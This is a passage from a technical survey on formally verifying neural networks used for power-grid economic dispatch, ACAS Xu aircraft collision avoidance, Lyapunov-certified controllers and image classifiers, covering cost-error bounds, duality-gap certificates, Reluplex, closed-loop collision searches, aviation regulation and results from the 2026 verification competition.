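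An operator could then ask for a strict bound on the narrower domain and accept a looser one on the full box. Checking whether a set of loads is in the narrower domain takes a few comparisons, so the control room can do it before each use of the network and send any loads outside that domain to a conventional solver.

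## Economic dispatch: bounding the cost error, and checking each decision

The dispatch networks in the earlier sections could set a generator above its maximum or supply the wrong amount of power. Many newer proxies cannot make either error, because a fixed calculation corrects the network's output before it is used. But a schedule that respects every generator limit and meets demand exactly can still cost far more than the cheapest one.

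Most of this work concerns economic dispatch, the version of DC-OPF that US grid operators solve every five minutes to run their real-time markets. The corrected networks do very well on average. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports their mean excess cost on six grids of 300 to 30,000 buses. It was between 0.2% and 0.8% on five of them, and 1.7% on the French grid.

### Hard limits and priced limits

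Suppose a grid has to supply 100 MW for an hour from two generators. One costs $20 per megawatt-hour and can produce up to 60 MW. The other costs $50 and can produce up to 100 MW. The cheapest schedule runs them at 60 and 40 MW and costs $3,200.

A network that outputs 50 and 40 MW falls 10 MW short of demand. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck correct the output by adding the same amount to every generator until the total matches demand, holding any generator that reaches a limit at that limit. Here the correction adds 5 MW to each, giving 55 and 45 MW, which is feasible but costs $3,350, $150 more than the optimal dispatch.

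Line limits are different because US operators treat them as soft, as Van Hentenryck notes. A schedule may overload a line, but its cost then includes a charge for the overload. "Cost" in this section always includes that charge, so a bound on the cost error does not prove that the lines stay within their ratings.

### Replacing two levels with one

The worst cost error over a domain of loads d is

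max over d of [cost of the network's schedule − cost of the cheapest schedule]

This is the two-level problem from DC dispatch, where the original program described the inner level through its optimality conditions, at the price of hundreds of extra binary variables. Chen and colleagues drop those conditions. They let the solver choose any feasible schedule y alongside the loads:

max over d and y of [cost of the network's schedule − cost of y]

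The compact problem has the same maximum as the two-level problem, even though it doesn't require y to be the cheapest schedule. Every solution of the two-level problem is also allowed in the compact one, so the compact maximum can't be lower. It can't be higher either, because if a pair (d, y) reaches the compact maximum, y must be the cheapest schedule for d. Otherwise, replacing y with a cheaper feasible schedule would increase the difference, which is already at its maximum. The pair is therefore also allowed in the two-level problem.

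In the example, if a solver tries y = (58, 42), which costs $3,260, the difference is $90. Lowering the cost of y increases the difference, so the solver ends at (60, 40), where the difference equals the true error of $150.

The trick works because the minus sign makes the solver minimize the cost of y. It fails when the inner and outer problems have opposing objectives, as in the line-switching game, where the attacker maximizes the loss and the defender minimizes it. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, faces the same difficulty in finding the largest possible distance between a prediction and its nearest feasible schedule. A solver free to choose any feasible schedule would choose the most distant one, so Tekeler had to use duality instead, and solved the problem exactly only for 3 and 14 buses. At 37 buses, the best remaining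 gap was 55%.

For cost errors on a 1,354-bus grid, the compact program has 1,353 binary variables after the solver's simplifications, compared with 7,281 for the two-level version. On a 300-bus grid, it ran 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast. The proof doesn't use convexity, so the method also covers problems for which the old optimality conditions don't work. Chen and colleagues show this on a network for the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. With 50 items, and values and capacity varying by 10%, the solver found the exact worst case in 11 minutes. With 80 items and 20% variation, it didn't finish in six hours.

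### Searching uphill for expensive mistakes

The commercial solver alone was poor at finding bad inputs, so Chen and colleagues added a gradient search. It works like the uphill search used on the larger DC networks, but it follows the slope of the cost error. The program runs many of these searches in parallel.

Each step needs the slope of the optimal cost, which would normally mean solving another dispatch problem. The researchers avoid this by solving 50,000 problems in advance. Each solution gives the optimal cost and the price of one more megawatt at each bus. These define a plane that touches the optimal cost at that load vector and lies on or below it everywhere else, because the optimal cost is a convex function of the loads. The highest of the 50,000 planes at a given load vector serves as an estimate of the optimal cost there.

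With the two generators above, meeting a demand of 40 MW costs $800, with a slope of $20 per MW, and meeting a demand of 100 MW costs $3,200, with a slope of $50 per MW. At 70 MW the two planes give $1,400 and $1,700, and the higher value happens to equal the true cost.

The planes never lie above the optimal cost, so the error estimate is never too low. Solving one ordinary dispatch problem at the final loads gives the correct error.

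### What six hours of solving left open

In these tests, each load equals its reference value multiplied by the sum of a shared level and an individual deviation of up to 5 percentage points. The shared level varies around 1 by a chosen percentage. This input domain is close to the correlated one suggested above for AC networks.

The table gives the worst cost errors in millions of dollars. The solver found the values in the "best found" column by starting from the gradient search's result.

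| Buses | Shared variation | Gradient search | Best found | Certified bound | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 0.545 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 63 s |
| 300 | 1% | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 2.8 min |
| 300 | 2% | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 7 min |
| 300 | 5% | 0.572 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 2.9 h |
| 300 | 10% | 0.572 | 0.597 | 3.82 | over 6 h |
| 300 | 20% | 0.572 | 0.583 | 9.29 | over 6 h |
| 1,354 | 0% | 0.381 | 0.381 | 26.0 | over 6 h |
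| 1,354 | 5% | 0.404 | 0.406 | 74.3 | over 6 h |
| 1,354 | 20% | 0.571 | 0.579 | 235.8 | over 6 h |

The errors on the 300-bus grid are large. The grid's reference demand is about 23,500 MW, so if the costs are hourly, an error of $0.651 million is about $28 per megawatt-hour, roughly the cost of generating the electricity.

The table's 5% row gives a better lower bound for the domains with 10% and 20% variation than their own rows do. Both domains include every load vector in the 5% domain, so their worst errors must be at least $0.651 million. For the 10% domain, six hours of solving found only $0.597 million.

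On the 1,354-bus grid with 20% variation, the exact worst error lies between $0.58 million and $236 million, a factor of about 400. Divided by the reference demand of 73,000 MW, that is between $8 and $3,200 per megawatt-hour.

An operator who can't accept an error of half a million dollars should reject this network based on the lower end alone. An operator with a limit of $5 million can't tell from the interval whether the network stays within it. The upper end shows that the network is acceptable only if the operator can tolerate a loss of $236 million in an hour. Intervals this wide also can't show which of two networks is better, or whether retraining helped.

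The true worst error could be well above the lower end of this range. The gradient search reached at least 88% of the exact value on the 300-bus cases that finished, but on a 118-bus grid with 20% variation it found an error of only $6,049. The solver established in a minute that the exact worst was $69,109. A similar miss on 1,354 buses would put the worst error at about $7 million. Even then, most of the $236 million would probably be relaxation gap, and Chen and colleagues attribute the unfinished cases mainly to weak linear relaxations.

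### A certificate for a single decision

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, bound the error of each decision as the network makes it, rather than the error over the whole domain. They can do this without knowing the optimal cost because linear programs have a property called weak duality, which lets them calculate a lower limit on that cost from a set of prices.

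In the two-generator example, suppose all the electricity sells for $45 per megawatt-hour:

- The proposed schedule costs 55·20 + 45·50 = $3,350.
- Every feasible schedule costs at least 45·100 − (45 − 20)·60 = $3,000.

The second line holds because cost equals revenue minus profit. Any schedule that meets demand brings in $4,500 of revenue. The cheap generator makes a profit of $25 on each megawatt-hour, so its profit is at most $1,500. The expensive one loses money on whatever it produces, so its profit is at most zero. Any schedule that meets demand must therefore cost at least $3,000.

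The $350 difference is the duality gap. It proves that the proposed schedule is at most $350 too expensive, or 11.7% of the lower bound. The true error is $150. The other $200 of the gap comes from using the wrong price. At the correct price of $50, the lower bound is exactly $3,200.

The method uses two networks. One proposes a schedule, and the other proposes prices for energy and for the use of each line. A formula converts the prices into a lower bound on the minimum cost, provided every generator has a limited output. Poor training of the price network loosens this bound but doesn't invalidate it. If the duality gap, which is the difference between the schedule's cost and the lower bound, is within the operator's tolerance, the system returns the schedule. Otherwise it discards the schedule and calls a classical solver.

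The check can reject good decisions. With the price at $45, even the optimal schedule has a duality gap of $200, or 6.7%, so a system with a tolerance of 5% would reject it and run the solver unnecessarily. This wastes time but does no other harm.

Training needs no solved examples, because the loss is the duality gap on randomly drawn loads. Klamkin and colleagues also tried a loss that ignores any gap below 1%, so that training concentrates on the cases that would otherwise go to the solver. On the 1,354-bus grid, this raised the speedup at a 1% tolerance from 589 to 1,783, but at a 0.5% tolerance the speedup fell from 168 to 1.9. An operator therefore needs to know roughly what the tolerance will be before training, even though the system will accept any value afterwards.

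### Results on 9,241 buses

The largest test used a model of the European grid with 9,241 buses and 240,000 load vectors, enough to simulate 10,000 versions of one day hour by hour. The classical solver took 711 seconds on 24 processors, and the networks alone took 0.64 seconds on one graphics processor. The full system, which guarantees that every answer is within a set tolerance of the optimum, was 1,113 times as fast as the solver at a tolerance of 2%, 925 times as fast at 1%, and 64 times as fast at 0.5%.

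A 925-fold speedup means a total time of about 0.77 seconds, which leaves 0.13 seconds for the solver. That is enough to solve about 40 of the 240,000 cases, if those 40 are of average difficulty.

The comparison is fair to the solver in some ways. Klamkin and colleagues assumed that its work divides perfectly among the 24 processors, and they used a formulation that adds line limits only as needed, which made the solver about 250 times faster on this grid than a more direct formulation. But they used an open-source solver, and the two methods ran on very different hardware. The saving in money would be smaller or larger than 925, depending on what the processors cost.

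The 1% is a proved bound for every decision, including those about untested loads, whereas the 925 is an average-case benchmark and holds only for loads like those in the test.

A schedule with a 1% gap can also overload a line. The experiments charge 150,000 per unit of overload, or $1,500 per megawatt if the unit is the usual 100 MW. Suppose generation costs $20 per megawatt-hour on average. Meeting the grid's reference demand of 312,000 MW then costs about $6.2 million an hour, and 1% of that is $62,000. A schedule with the optimal generation cost could therefore overload a single line by about 40 MW and stay within the 1% gap. At high demand, the optimal schedule may itself overload some lines, and the certificate only compares the network's schedule with the optimal one. An operator who needs the lines to stay within their ratings has to check the flows separately, using values the system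 already calculates.

### Other ways to bound the optimal cost

The lower bound can also be computed without training a network. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) treats the dispatch problem itself as if it were a neural network. Its inputs are the generator outputs and flexible demands, each within its limits, and its output is the market surplus, which is the value of the electricity minus its cost and any penalties. Interval arithmetic gives a ceiling on the surplus that any schedule could achieve. The method scales to a grid of 8,316 buses with thousands of possible line failures. On small cases, the mean gap was just under 4%, so this bound would often be too loose for a tolerance of 1%. Tekeler and colleagues propose it for the less demanding task of finding cases where the ceiling is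 negative, so that no schedule can produce a positive surplus.

The interval can be narrower if it only has to contain the optimal cost with high probability. In *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) start from certified lower and upper bounds on the optimal cost. On a set of solved cases, they measure where the true optimum lay relative to those bounds, and choose a narrower interval that would have contained it in, say, 95% of them. For a new case from the same distribution, the interval then contains the optimum with at least 95% probability.

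This helps someone decide which of many problems deserve more computing time. It is a weaker basis for trusting a particular decision, because the 95% is an average over cases and the failures could all fall on unusual days.

### Should an operator verify the whole domain first?

Klamkin and colleagues argue that whole-domain verification is the wrong way to decide whether to adopt a network. It takes a lot of computation, and they say that using it as a screen "leads to overly pessimistic conclusions". Networks with an average error below 1% can have worst-case errors above 100%, so a strict screen might reject every network, including those that fail on only a handful of inputs. With a check on each decision, those few inputs go to a solver, so the network's errors on them do no damage. The check also works with any type of neuron. The objection carries some weight because Klamkin's two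 coauthors, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, helped to write both the study of compact verification and the one that verified DC networks on up to 2,869 buses.

For batch studies, they are probably right. A planner who simulates 10,000 possible days has a solver available and can wait a few more minutes. A proved range of $0.58 million to $236 million would not help the planner decide whether to use the network.

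The case for whole-domain proofs is stronger when the answer has to arrive on time. Nellikkath and colleagues argue for such proofs because it is difficult to know how a black box will perform across the entire range of possible inputs. Checking each decision moves that uncertainty from cost to time, because nobody knows in advance how many decisions will fail the check and go to the solver. If the failed cases were of average difficulty, the speedup on the 9,241-bus grid would fall to about 530 with 0.1% of cases failing, 90 with 1%, and 10 with 10%. If every case failed, the system would be slightly slower than the solver alone.

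Failures are also likely to happen at the same time. If a storm pushes the loads outside the range seen in training, all 10,000 scenarios for that day may fail at once, just when the operator needs results quickly. Van Hentenryck describes a dashboard that estimates the risks of the next 24 hours by simulating thousands of scenarios, each with 288 dispatch problems. One scenario takes about 15 minutes with a solver and 5 seconds with a network. If most cases fell back to the solver, the dashboard's risk estimates would not be ready in time.

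Someone could also cause this deliberately. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes inputs designed to slow a network down or increase its energy use. Some exploit networks that stop computing early on easy inputs, much as the dispatch system can return a schedule without calling the solver. One attack raised the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged, so checking the quality of the answers would have revealed very little. In the dispatch system, an attacker who can alter the load data could cause a much larger slowdown, because solving a case takes about a thousand times as long as certifying it. An attacker who has the weights could find such inputs with a gradient search on the duality gap. Klamkin and colleagues do not test their system against such attacks.

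The damage is limited, because an operator with enough processors to solve every case loses almost nothing, and one who runs out of time still has the network's schedule and a proven bound on its error, even if that bound is 4% instead of 1%. The danger is mainly to an operator who has come to depend on the network's speed and no longer has enough processors to solve every case.

Proving a bound on the duality gap over a whole domain would remove much of the disagreement. If a verifier could show that the gap stays below 1% for every load vector in some region, the system would never call the solver there, so its speed would be guaranteed as well as its quality. This should be easier than bounding the true cost error, because the duality gap is an explicit formula in the outputs of two networks, with no optimization problem inside it. But the formula multiplies loads by predicted prices,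 so the verifier would have to relax these products, and the resulting bound could be too loose to use.

### A network made of solver steps

*Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) needs neither the verifier nor the fallback. Each layer of its network is one step of a known optimization algorithm, and the network repeats that layer until the schedule stops changing. Chehade and Zhu prove that, for a DC problem that meets standard conditions, a schedule that no longer changes is optimal and feasible, whatever the trained parameter values. Training affects only the number of steps needed. The method also treats line limits as hard constraints instead of putting a price on overloads.

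In the experiments, training adjusted only two numbers for each grid, both controlling step size, so the trained network is closer to a well-tuned solver than to the other networks in this section. On the 9,241-bus grid, the mean excess cost was 0.017%. Some lines were overloaded because the network stopped before it fully converged, and the worst overload in each test case averaged 0.32% of the line's rating.

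The guarantee again covers quality but not speed, since the proof doesn't limit the number of steps. On the 1,354-bus grid, the network still overloaded lines by 4.09 MW after 2,400 steps, and needed 10,000 to reduce that to 0.004 MW. If an operator has to stop early, the remaining overloads and any power imbalance are easy to measure, but the excess cost is not, unless the operator also calculates a lower bound from the prices that the algorithm produces along the way.

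## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about single advisories and whole encounters

A collision-avoidance system issues a new advisory every second while both aircraft keep moving, so whether they collide depends on a series of advisories. A dispatch schedule is simpler to judge because an engineer can check it alone against the grid's limits. The most studied collision-avoidance example is ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) when to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Researchers have proved many properties of the single advisories its neural networks issue, but those networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision.

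### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated a table of scores in advance. Seven variables describe a situation: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each situation, the table contains a score for each of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, and the others are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

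Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A coarser version with 120 million situations still needed over 2 GB, whereas existing avionics could have held a table under 120 MB. They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, cutting the storage to 2.4 MB. In millions of simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency because they smooth out the jumps between table entries.

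Most verification studies use a set of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and outputs a score for each advisory, where lower is better.

These networks are least accurate when the table calls for a turn, which is when accuracy matters most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Not every disagreement is dangerous, because a weak turn in place of a strong one also counts. The networks may also have been trained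 on a different version of the table, since the one used in this comparison has about 90 million situations per previous advisory and the one Julian and colleagues describe has 24 million.

### Reluplex: ten properties in ten days

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first work to verify networks of this size. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. General-purpose solvers also performed poorly. Gurobi solved three of eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

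Reluplex extends the simplex method, which solves linear problems by starting from values that break some of the constraints and repairing them one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU as one more constraint to repair. It gives every neuron separate variables for its input and output, and lets the two disagree for a while. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1, and we ask whether its output can be at least 0.5:

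1. All variables start at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so the solver raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU, so the solver raises the input to 0.5.
4. The neuron's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at zero.

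All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and the solver found it without splitting any neuron into separate on and off cases. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

The solver proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks the solver finished checking.

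| | Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
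| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | false | 11 |
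| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The solver used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but note that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

The ACAS Xu benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses the same networks and has 186 problems based on the same ten properties. Each problem has a limit of 116 seconds, so a verifier can take at most six hours in total. Reluplex took about ten days on the cases it finished, though on different hardware.

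### Is the network wrong, or the property?

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network's advisory differed from the table's. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, which Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix. Property 2, however, was too strict. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may go on doing so when the intruder is far away.

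Boniol and colleagues later checked the original tables against the same properties. Property 8 holds in the table, which supports the view that the error was in the network. But for some previous advisories, the tables violate properties 1, 2, 5 and 7. Boniol and colleagues see a conflict between these results and the earlier proofs, and ask whether the table or the property should be the final authority.

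The conflict is smaller than it looks. Katz and colleagues checked properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table satisfies both in that case. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores. Boniol and colleagues used a format that doesn't store scores, so they must have checked modified versions of these properties.

Binary decision diagrams are also an alternative to the networks. A diagram stores a table's decisions as a graph of yes-or-no tests and merges identical parts, which reduces each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory. With one intruder, this removes the original reason for using a network, which was to save memory. With several intruders, the diagrams are not enough, because ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each intruder and the diagrams contain only the winning advisory.

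Another option is to keep the network and add a safety net, which consults stored parts of the table wherever the network is unreliable, much as the dispatch system passes difficult cases to a solver. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers this as a route to certification for similar networks, because a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. Boniol and colleagues put the storage at 65 MB or more for one table. Since a safety net only makes the network agree with the table, it can't make the system safer than the table.

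### A property that holds in every collision

Property 3 shows why a proof about one advisory doesn't prove that the whole encounter is safe. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and almost head-on, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second, during which even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. All 42 networks tested satisfy property 3, yet every encounter it covers ends in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are at the same altitude.

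The property is still worth checking, because a network that advised "clear of conflict" here would clearly be faulty. But the outcome of the encounter depends on the advisories of the preceding minute, and a poor advisory may do no harm if a better one follows a second later.

### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together as a closed loop. They set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions in every encounter within their operating range. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, in any direction. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

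They made assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once. They also added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the verifier can simply run the network on each one, whatever its size or type of neuron. The search works backwards:

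1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. At the coarsest setting there are about 1.27 million.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves that the system can't reach that collision, or until the aircraft are far enough apart for an encounter to begin, which gives a path to a collision.

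The search found such a path within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four collisions in detail, with speeds in feet per second:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but still collided |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
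| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising a right turn for the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right just before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying because, judging by their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have missed each other by about 4,300 feet if both had flown straight on. In the fourth, the switch came when the intruder was directly behind the ownship, where the input for the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

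### Would simulation have found them?

Designers usually evaluate such systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of collisions with and without the system. This is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but a system that prevents a thousand collisions and causes ten would still score well.

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations for each of two cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, there were on average 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. When the altitude difference was closing, the average was 0.07, so a batch of 1.5 million would have had a 93% chance of containing no collisions. In this second case, the simulations found no collisions with the ownship flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

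The low frequencies count in the system's favour, but only for encounters as random as the simulated ones. An operator whose drones always fly slowly near fast traffic would face the dangerous combinations much more often than they occurred in the simulations.

### The encounters proved safe

The collisions mostly involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried the proof again with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a large server.

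The result has limited practical value, because that range is faster than airliners normally cruise and few unmanned aircraft reach it. It also applies only to the system with rounding, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to build rounding into the aircraft. The proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the proof to continuous time. These limits don't affect the collisions they found.

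Some proofs exist for lower speeds, but each covers only one pair of speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a simpler horizontal system safe with the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, using 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran later proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, at the same speeds in 61 seconds. Their server had 128 virtual processors, so the proof took at most about two processor-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can account for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran's did not.

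### Single-step proofs that last

A property of single advisories is enough to prove a whole encounter safe if it guarantees that the next state is safe too. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this idea for vertical collision avoidance. Earlier work had proved that an aircraft stays safe for as long as its advisories follow certain rules. The verifier therefore only has to show that every advisory the network gives follows those rules to prove the aircraft safe for unlimited time.

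Controllers that hold a system at a target, such as a balancing robot, can have a similar guarantee. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains how to check one with a neural network verifier. The central condition is that V shrinks at every step:

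V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state), for some κ between 0 and 1

The verifier must prove this for every state in a region where V is at most some constant c, and must also prove that no step leaves the box of states it has checked. The next state is then in the same region, so the condition applies again, and every path from the region leads to the target.

For example, suppose a deviation x from the target grows by 20% per step, and a small ReLU network reduces it by x, up to a maximum of 1. A deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.1, and one of 4 shrinks to 1.2·4 − 1 = 3.8, but one of 6 grows to 6.2. With V = |x| and κ = 0.05, the condition holds for all deviations up to 4, so the network corrects any of them. It can also correct any deviation below 5, but proving that requires a smaller κ.

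*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a result for a magnet that holds an iron ball at a fixed height, a system with three state variables. The dReal solver proved that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a chosen domain around that height. The certified region is the set of states where the Lyapunov function V stays below a constant small enough to keep the whole set inside the domain. In numerical tests, V also decreased at many states outside this region, which suggests that the controller works over a wider range than the proof covers.

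Three state variables is typical for a verified controller. The 2026 verification competition includes safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verified controllers for six systems, but notes that the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges the certified region without retraining the network, and also leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

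The dispatch proofs covered hundreds of loads, but a Lyapunov condition with the same number of variables is harder to prove. Near the target, both sides of the inequality approach zero, so even a small relaxation gap can make the proof fail there. The verifier has to bound the system's motion as well as the network.

### What aviation regulators have asked for

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, describes their joint study of how formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, could support the approval of machine learning. In slides presenting the project for Collins, Cofer (2023) calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for some key certification objectives, which is weaker than an accepted means. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment,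 a task that avoids the closed-loop problem.

MLEAP, a later research project on approving machine learning, used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. The project examined whether training data are representative, how well a model generalizes, and how robust it is. In its account of the project, EASA calls formal methods "efficient means to meet certification objectives". EASA planned to use the project's findings in its rulemaking.

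EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers systems that assist people or work with them. A drone that follows its own advisories without human involvement may fall outside that scope.

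A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards such requirements. That month, EASA (2026) presented a paper to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that lists the 2025 proposal alongside a third issue of its machine learning guidance, which was also still a proposal.

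## Image classifiers and small transformers: how large a network can be proved

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons and five inputs. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and up to hundreds of millions of parameters, so they better show how verification scales. The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. In 2026, one verifier proved all 18 properties in a benchmark on an image network with 138 million parameters, but it left 77 of 200 problems unsettled on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

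### Robustness around a single image

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness, which means that the network keeps its label when someone changes one particular image slightly. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the standard definition. Let x₀ be an image that the network labels c, and let N(x)ᵢ be its score for label i. The network is robust at x₀ within a distance ε if

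N(x)_c − N(x)ᵢ > 0 for every other label i, and for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 allows every value to move up or down by two steps.

The power-grid proofs established one claim for every load in the domain. Such a claim is harder to state for images, because nobody has a formula for which pictures show a cat. Local robustness avoids this difficulty by starting from an image with a known label. Any classifier that uses two or more labels has a boundary between them, and a tiny change to an image beside that boundary can change its label. No useful classifier can therefore keep its label under every small change to every image. A global claim has to be weaker. For example, it could cover only images on which the network is confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*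 (2026) is one recent attempt to verify global robustness.

Local claims are also easier to prove for a network of the same size, because few neurons can switch so close to a single image. At ε = 2/255 each pixel value covers at most 1.6% of its range, whereas each load in the dispatch proofs covers 40% of its maximum. Building a whole-domain proof out of local ones isn't practical, because an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 inputs, and covering all such images would take 64³⁰⁷², or about 10⁵⁵⁴⁹, boxes of that size.

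This kind of splitting does work when there are few inputs. The annual competition includes 32 problems on networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. The properties cover the whole square of allowed inputs, and five tools settled all 32.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives the most complete account of what verifiers can do. The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory and solved 3,164 of them, or 94%.

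That average makes the field look better than it is, because almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of those problems. The table shows the winner's results on that benchmark and on six image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
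| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
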